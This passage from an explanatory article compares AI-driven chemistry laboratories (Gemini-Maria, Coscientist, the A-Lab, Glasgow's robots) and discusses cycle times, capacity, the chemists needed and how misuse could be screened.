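The October project was also faster, with Gemini-Maria taking 31 days. OpenAI counts three months for its project, from the first prompt on March 4 to sharing the results with outside experts on June 4. The difference is weak evidence that Gemini is better at chemistry, because Molecule.one had already finished one project by October, and OpenAI's three months included tests of three other proposals.

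### Coscientist

Sizov compares the Gemini project with two AI-run laboratories from 2023, Coscientist and the A-Lab. Gabe Gomes's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist around OpenAI's GPT-4 and described it in *Nature*. The model could search the web, read laboratory equipment manuals, write code and send commands to a pipetting robot.

In Coscientist's main chemical test, the researchers asked it to carry out a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira coupling with the compounds on hand. It looked up conditions, chose the right substrates for each reaction, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. When a command for the heating device failed, it consulted the manual and corrected the code. Measurements afterwards showed both products.

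During Coscientist's run, people moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. In that sense it was more autonomous than Gemini-Maria, but its task was much easier, because both reactions are decades old and thousands of papers describe conditions that work. Comparing the systems' autonomy therefore means little without also comparing the difficulty of their tasks.

### The A-Lab and the dispute over its materials

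The other 2023 project was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Gerbrand Ceder's group worked with researchers from Google DeepMind. It made inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates, instead of organic molecules. The researchers gave it a list of target materials that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published research, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, which reveals how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. When a recipe failed, the system used the result to choose another.

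The paper in *Nature* originally reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. Сизов gives 36 of 57 but links to the same paper, so both counts describe the same experiment, and the lower one presumably reflects a later correction. It reduces the success rate from 71 to 63 percent.

The more serious dispute was over whether the materials were new. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues examined the diffraction data and concluded, in a 2024 critique in *PRX Energy*, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis unreliable and objected to how the predictions treated disorder.

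Disorder here means that different elements share the same positions in a crystal. A calculation might predict a new compound in which two metals each have their own positions, but in the furnace the metals may mix at random over those positions and form a compound that chemists already know. The two versions can have the same overall composition and very similar diffraction patterns. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

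Ceder replied that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction data better. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did make the powders. But a laboratory hasn't automated discovery if it cannot distinguish new materials from known ones, so his reply gives less support to the claim to have found new materials.

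This mistake is less likely in the Gemini project, because chemists can check its products by mass spectrometry and NMR. But the A-Lab dispute shows that an error in the automated analysis can affect dozens of results at once, and that specialists may find it only after publication.

### Glasgow's searches for unknown reactions

Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow was using robots to search for new reactions well before language models could plan experiments. In a 2018 paper in *Nature*, the group described a robot that mixed simple compounds, measured the mixtures and classified them as reactive or unreactive. A machine-learning model used the results to predict which other mixtures would react. After the robot had tried a little over 10 percent of about 1,000 combinations, the predictions were more than 80 percent accurate. A chemist followed up on the promising mixtures by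 hand and found four new reactions.

The group went further in 2021, with a search that combined 15 starting compounds in 1,018 reactions. It revealed a new light-driven reaction and an unexpected behaviour of TosMIC, a well-known reagent. Several TosMIC molecules joined in a cascade that formed five new carbon–carbon bonds. The group argued that nobody could have predicted this from known chemistry.

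The Glasgow systems looked for any sign of a reaction, without a particular product in mind. That approach is more likely to find something surprising, but much of what it finds may have no use. Gemini-Maria started from published chemistry and a type of bond that drug makers already want, so its results are more likely to be useful but tend to stay close to what chemists have already written. In both cases, people turned a promising signal into an established reaction.

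The next table sets the five efforts side by side.

| Project | What people supplied | What the system decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2018 and 2021 | Starting compounds and follow-up | Which mixtures to try next | Several new reactions |
| Coscientist, 2023 | Two known reactions to carry out | Conditions, volumes and robot code | Both expected products |
| A-Lab, 2023 | A list of target materials | Recipes and changes after failures | 36 of 57 targets, novelty disputed |
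| OAI-M1-03, 2026 | Reaction class, steering and choice of proposals | Substrate class, additive and follow-up | Higher yields in a known reaction |
| Gemini project, 2026 | Brief, hints and diagnosis | Reaction, substrates and plate layout | A one-pot combination of known reactions |

The clearest change since 2023 is that the two 2026 systems proposed much of the goal themselves, while Coscientist and the A-Lab worked out how to reach goals that people had chosen. Progress in running a laboratory without help is harder to see, because the newer systems attempted harder tasks and had more help from chemists.

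### The comparison that is missing

None of these projects gave the same task to chemists without the AI, or to the AI without chemists, so even if we know what work each did, we don't know how much each contributed to the result.

A small team of chemists with the same brief and robots, but without the AI, might have done well in October. They could have thought of nitrogen deletion within a few days, since the relevant papers are well known. They would probably have started with a few flasks, seen the reaction fail, and found the incompatible ingredients before filling a plate. But they might also have spent weeks choosing between ideas, or settled on a safer one.

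One extra run of each kind would not settle the matter, because research projects succeed or fail partly by luck. If chemists alone succeeded in 30 percent of such projects and chemists with the AI in 60 percent, a trial would need about 40 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The robots could easily run the reactions, at around 500 per project, but few companies would pay for 40 projects without AI, each lasting a month, just for comparison.

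Parts of the comparison would take little effort. Molecule.one could give Gemini-Maria the results of the first 384 experiments again, without the chemists' findings, and ask it for an explanation and a new plan. Repeating this twenty times would show how often the AI identifies the incompatible ingredients. The test would have to use the October version of the system with web search turned off, because the answer is now public.

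The June project left a similar question unanswered. OpenAI reports that three of the four proposals chemists chose for testing worked in the laboratory, but nobody knows how the proposals the chemists rejected would have done. If Maria Lab tested four of those, picked at random from the same shortlist, and three also worked, the chemists' selection would look much less important than it does now.

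## What running many such projects at once would change

In the June project, chemists chose four of GPT-5.4's thousands of proposals to test in the laboratory. With enough automated laboratories, far fewer would go untested. Sizov says the early promise of AI-driven discovery lies in running thousands of projects like October's in parallel. Jastrzębski expects AI systems to eventually repeat thousands of research cycles on their own, which he says could lead to "alien science", with entirely new ways of approaching scientific questions. He says that Molecule.one isn't copying the way humans discover things, and that the result needn't compete with people.

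### Why cheap experiments favour risky ideas

The argument for the forecast is mostly about cost. In his essay on the June project, Jastrzębski writes that scientists have had to be conservative for centuries because experiments were scarce and expensive. If AI generates ideas quickly and robots make experiments cheap, a laboratory can try hundreds of plausible ideas at once instead of choosing a few.

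Suppose a safe idea has a 50 percent chance of a small improvement, and a risky one has a 2 percent chance of a result worth 50 times as much. On average, the risky idea is worth twice as much as the safe one. But a chemist who can test only five ideas in a year would have about a 90 percent chance of getting nothing from five risky ones, which could put their job at risk. A laboratory that tests 200 risky ideas has less than a 2 percent chance of getting nothing.

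Jastrzębski calls this "engineered serendipity", and TEMPO is his example, since GPT-5.4 doubted that it would help and the laboratory tested it anyway.

The calculation assumes that the ideas fail independently. If one model produces all 200 from the same papers, they may share a mistake. If there is a 30 percent chance of a mistake that makes every idea fail, the chance of any success can't exceed 70 percent, however many ideas the robots test. Using several models, or asking chemists for some of the ideas, would reduce this risk.

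The June project was also less adventurous than one would expect from the argument, because the laboratory tested only four proposals, which chemists had chosen. It took risks only within one proposal, where it could test ten oxidants. A laboratory that worked as Jastrzębski describes would test hundreds of proposals and expect most to fail.

An expert consulted by XYZ compared the choice of TEMPO to Move 37, a famous surprise move by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Both choices were surprising, but AlphaGo played Move 37 because its calculations favoured it, whereas GPT-5.4 listed TEMPO mainly as a way to study the reaction.

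AlphaGo had also practised by playing a huge number of games against itself, which was possible because a computer can play and score a game of Go very quickly. Connor Coley is a chemical engineer at MIT who has built both planning software and robotic equipment for chemistry. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026), he notes that AI has done well in fully digital fields like this, where a system can check its own progress by simulation. But chemists still have to run physical experiments to find out whether an idea works.

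### Where the 31 days went

How soon a laboratory could repeat the cycle thousands of times depends on how long each cycle takes and which steps take up that time. The dates Сизов gives provide only part of this information.

| Period | Length | Work | Would more computing shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2–5 | 3 days | Gemini-Maria found an idea and wrote a plan | Yes |
| October 5–12 | 7 days | No details given | Unclear |
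| October 12–14 | 2 days | Half an hour of layout by Maria AI, then changes by chemists | Hardly |
| October 14–20 | 6 days | Robots and instruments, then analysis by Maria AI | Perhaps |
| October 20–November 1 | 12 days | Chemists' tests and experiments, the second round and the last runs | In part |

Even the three days of planning may overstate the AI's working time. October 2 was a Friday and October 5 a Monday, so the plan could have been ready on Saturday but not read until Monday. Ten of the 31 days fell on weekends. The team may well have worked on some of them, but a project that depends on people tends to follow their work schedules.

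Faster computing alone would therefore have saved little. If it speeds up a share f of a project by a factor k, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. Planning took at most three of the 30 days between the project's first and last dates, so even with instant planning the project would have taken at least 27 days, a speed-up of at most 1.11. If better software had also removed five of the six days between the first round and its analysis, the total could have fallen to 22 days, a speed-up of 1.36.

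Avoiding the failed round would have saved much more time. If Gemini-Maria had spotted the incompatible ingredients before October 14, the team could have had a working reaction on October 20 and spent the rest of the month testing its range. Testing a few wells first would probably have helped more than extra computing to catch the problem.

The first round took eight days. At that speed, a thousand cycles would take about 22 years if each built on the one before. To fit them into one year, a laboratory would have to finish each cycle, including the chemistry, in under nine hours, and many reactions alone take longer than that.

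For now, thousands of cycles would have to come mostly from running projects side by side, for example 100 projects of ten cycles each. That covers more chemistry in less depth, because each project can build on at most nine earlier cycles of its own. Results from one project could still inform the others. A model that reads the results of all 100 every morning might find that the same reagent fails in reactions that no single chemist would think to compare. Such comparisons seem more likely than speed to produce anything that deserves the name "alien science".

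The October project looked more like a graduate student's first month, with one failed plan and help from experienced chemists.

### Robots, money and chemists

Parallel projects need robots, and the capacity figures are fairly encouraging. The October project used 487 automated reactions. At its stated capacity, Maria Lab could run about 53,000 in 31 days, enough for roughly 109 projects of that size. Running a thousand at a time would need about nine such laboratories. The June project used far more reactions, 10,080 over three months, and Maria Lab could run only about 15 projects of that size at once.

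Paying customers already use much of this capacity. Byrski told XYZ that interest from potential customers was growing and that the laboratory's capacity was becoming a constraint. Molecule.one plans to expand its site near Warsaw and open a similar laboratory in the United States, at a cost of millions of złoty each (a million złoty is about €235,000). If a new laboratory costs five million złoty, eight new ones would cost 40 million, roughly what the company had raised from grants and investors by the time of the interview. That's a small sum for a large drug maker, though chemicals, repairs and staff would add to it every year.

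Robots can also work at night. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab running unattended after midnight in a Berkeley basement. A machine that never stops works 168 hours a week, compared with a person's 40. But if a batch fails at seven on a Friday evening and only a chemist can find out why, the batch waits 62 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

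Adding chemists is much harder than adding robots. If a project like October's takes 200 hours of chemists' work, a thousand projects would take 200,000 hours, or more than 1,300 chemists working full time for a month. Molecule.one had about 30 employees when XYZ interviewed Byrski, and not all of them are chemists. In a month, 20 chemists could spend about three hours on each project, which is probably enough to read a summary and one or two of the papers behind it.

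A company could save time by dropping projects that look hopeless and giving its chemists only the promising ones. That rule would probably have ended G-M1-001-RA on October 20, when it had one success in 384 experiments. A better rule might have kept it because of the intermediates. Losing it would matter less if hundreds of other projects were running, but the same rule would discard other good ideas with one bad ingredient, and nobody would know how many.

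The opposite mistake, reporting a success that isn't real, would also become more common. If 50 of 1,000 projects rested on an idea that works, and the automated analysis recognised 80 percent of these but wrongly reported success in 2 percent of the rest, the company would have 40 real discoveries and 19 false ones. Chemists would have to tell them apart. A stricter test would remove many of the false ones, but also some of the odd, weak signals that engineered serendipity depends on.

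The expert in XYZ says that people's ability to analyse results and make decisions hasn't sped up, and that nobody should try to force it. They also worry about how depending on algorithms will affect human expertise. The October project gives this worry some support. The chemists could find the fault because they knew how to test a failed reaction, which people learn by running reactions that fail. If AI and robots take over the routine experiments, companies will have to train future troubleshooters some other way.

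### Ideas that a laboratory cannot test

Coley calls the distance between proposing a molecule and making it the "execution gap". In his view, AI has sped up design, but ideas were never the bottleneck. Some molecules take months or years to make, and AI's top-scoring designs often disappoint once made.

Part of the gap is a lack of detail. Coley compares AI-written recipes to a classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The instructions seem complete until someone follows them literally and finds no step for opening the jar. A published procedure may also leave out how fast to add a reagent or what to do when a solid clumps, because an experienced chemist would know.

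The remaining obstacles are physical. Powders stick, thick liquids don't flow through narrow tips, and some intermediates fall apart before the next step. Coley describes today's best autonomous laboratories as "fenced-in explorers", fast and reliable but limited to ideas their equipment can test. Maria Lab fits this description, since GPT-5.4 dropped ideas that were awkward to run there. A thousand projects in nine copies of the same laboratory would all have the same limit.

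The limits of the equipment weaken the case for "alien science" more than the shortage of chemists does, since a company can hire chemists. A system that learns only from reactions in small wells will get better at chemistry that works in small wells. It may never try a reaction that needs, for example, a gas under high pressure or a solid that won't dissolve. New equipment would allow a wider range of reactions, but each new kind of machine takes engineers time to build and has its own faults.

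Coley also argues that these laboratories should be judged by how much they speed up learning, through faster experimental loops and fewer dead ends, rather than by how many experiments they run or how much data they collect. By that measure, the few tests that explained the first round's results were worth more than the round's 384 experiments.

He is still optimistic about the long run. If the gap closes, he expects laboratories to find reaction pathways and hypotheses that no individual researcher could have listed, a forecast close to Jastrzębski's. Asking for a real experiment might then feel much like asking for a long computer simulation. People would concentrate on the goals, ethics and starting assumptions of research.

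Patients would still see the gains slowly, because a new reaction helps chemists make candidate drugs, which then have to go through years of testing in animals and people. Finding many more reactions wouldn't shorten clinical trials, but it could give drug makers better molecules to test.

### Misuse

If ordering an experiment becomes as easy as running a simulation, more people will be able to do it, including some who want to make something harmful. The expert in XYZ warns that a much broader group could misuse AI agents because doing so no longer takes a specialist. A language model alone can give someone a plan they may be unable to carry out, but a system connected to a laboratory can also test and correct the plan, which helps people make harmful compounds as well as useful ones.

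One way to prevent misuse is to screen requests before any planning starts. Google DeepMind (2026) had independent evaluators test Co-Scientist, its AI research assistant, for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. It then built classifiers, programs that sort requests, to flag unethical research goals and make unsafe information less likely to appear. Co-Scientist is a different system from Gemini-Maria, but the same kind of filter could check the briefs given to Gemini-Maria.

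Such filters miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. If ten of 10,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would raise about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. A few people could review these in a week or so. The filter would still miss about one harmful request in every 20,000 requests screened, and people who hide their purpose would get past it more often.

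Checking only the first request also misses later changes to the project. In June, GPT-5.4 started with greener solvents and ended up with TEMPO. That drift was harmless, but it shows how far a project can move from its brief, and a system that runs many cycles without people could move further. It would be safer to check the expected products of every plate before the robots start and require a person's approval for anything doubtful.

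In the October project, this check would have fit naturally when chemists went over the plate layout before the first round. But they were looking for chemical problems and still missed one that affected nearly every well, so a quick look by a busy chemist is weak protection. The reviewer would need time and a specific list of things to look for, and the chemists would not have that time with a thousand projects running.

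Each well holds at most a few milligrams of product, which offers some protection, but someone could still take the recipe elsewhere and use it on a larger scale. A laboratory therefore has to control who receives its results as well as what materials leave the building.

A company can do this more easily when it knows its customers. Molecule.one licenses Maria to other businesses for research projects, which gives it a chance to find out who they are and what they want. A service open to anyone with a credit card would have much less information about its customers. If one careful company turns a customer away, that customer can try another, which is a good reason to want international law instead of each company's own rules, as the expert in XYZ does.
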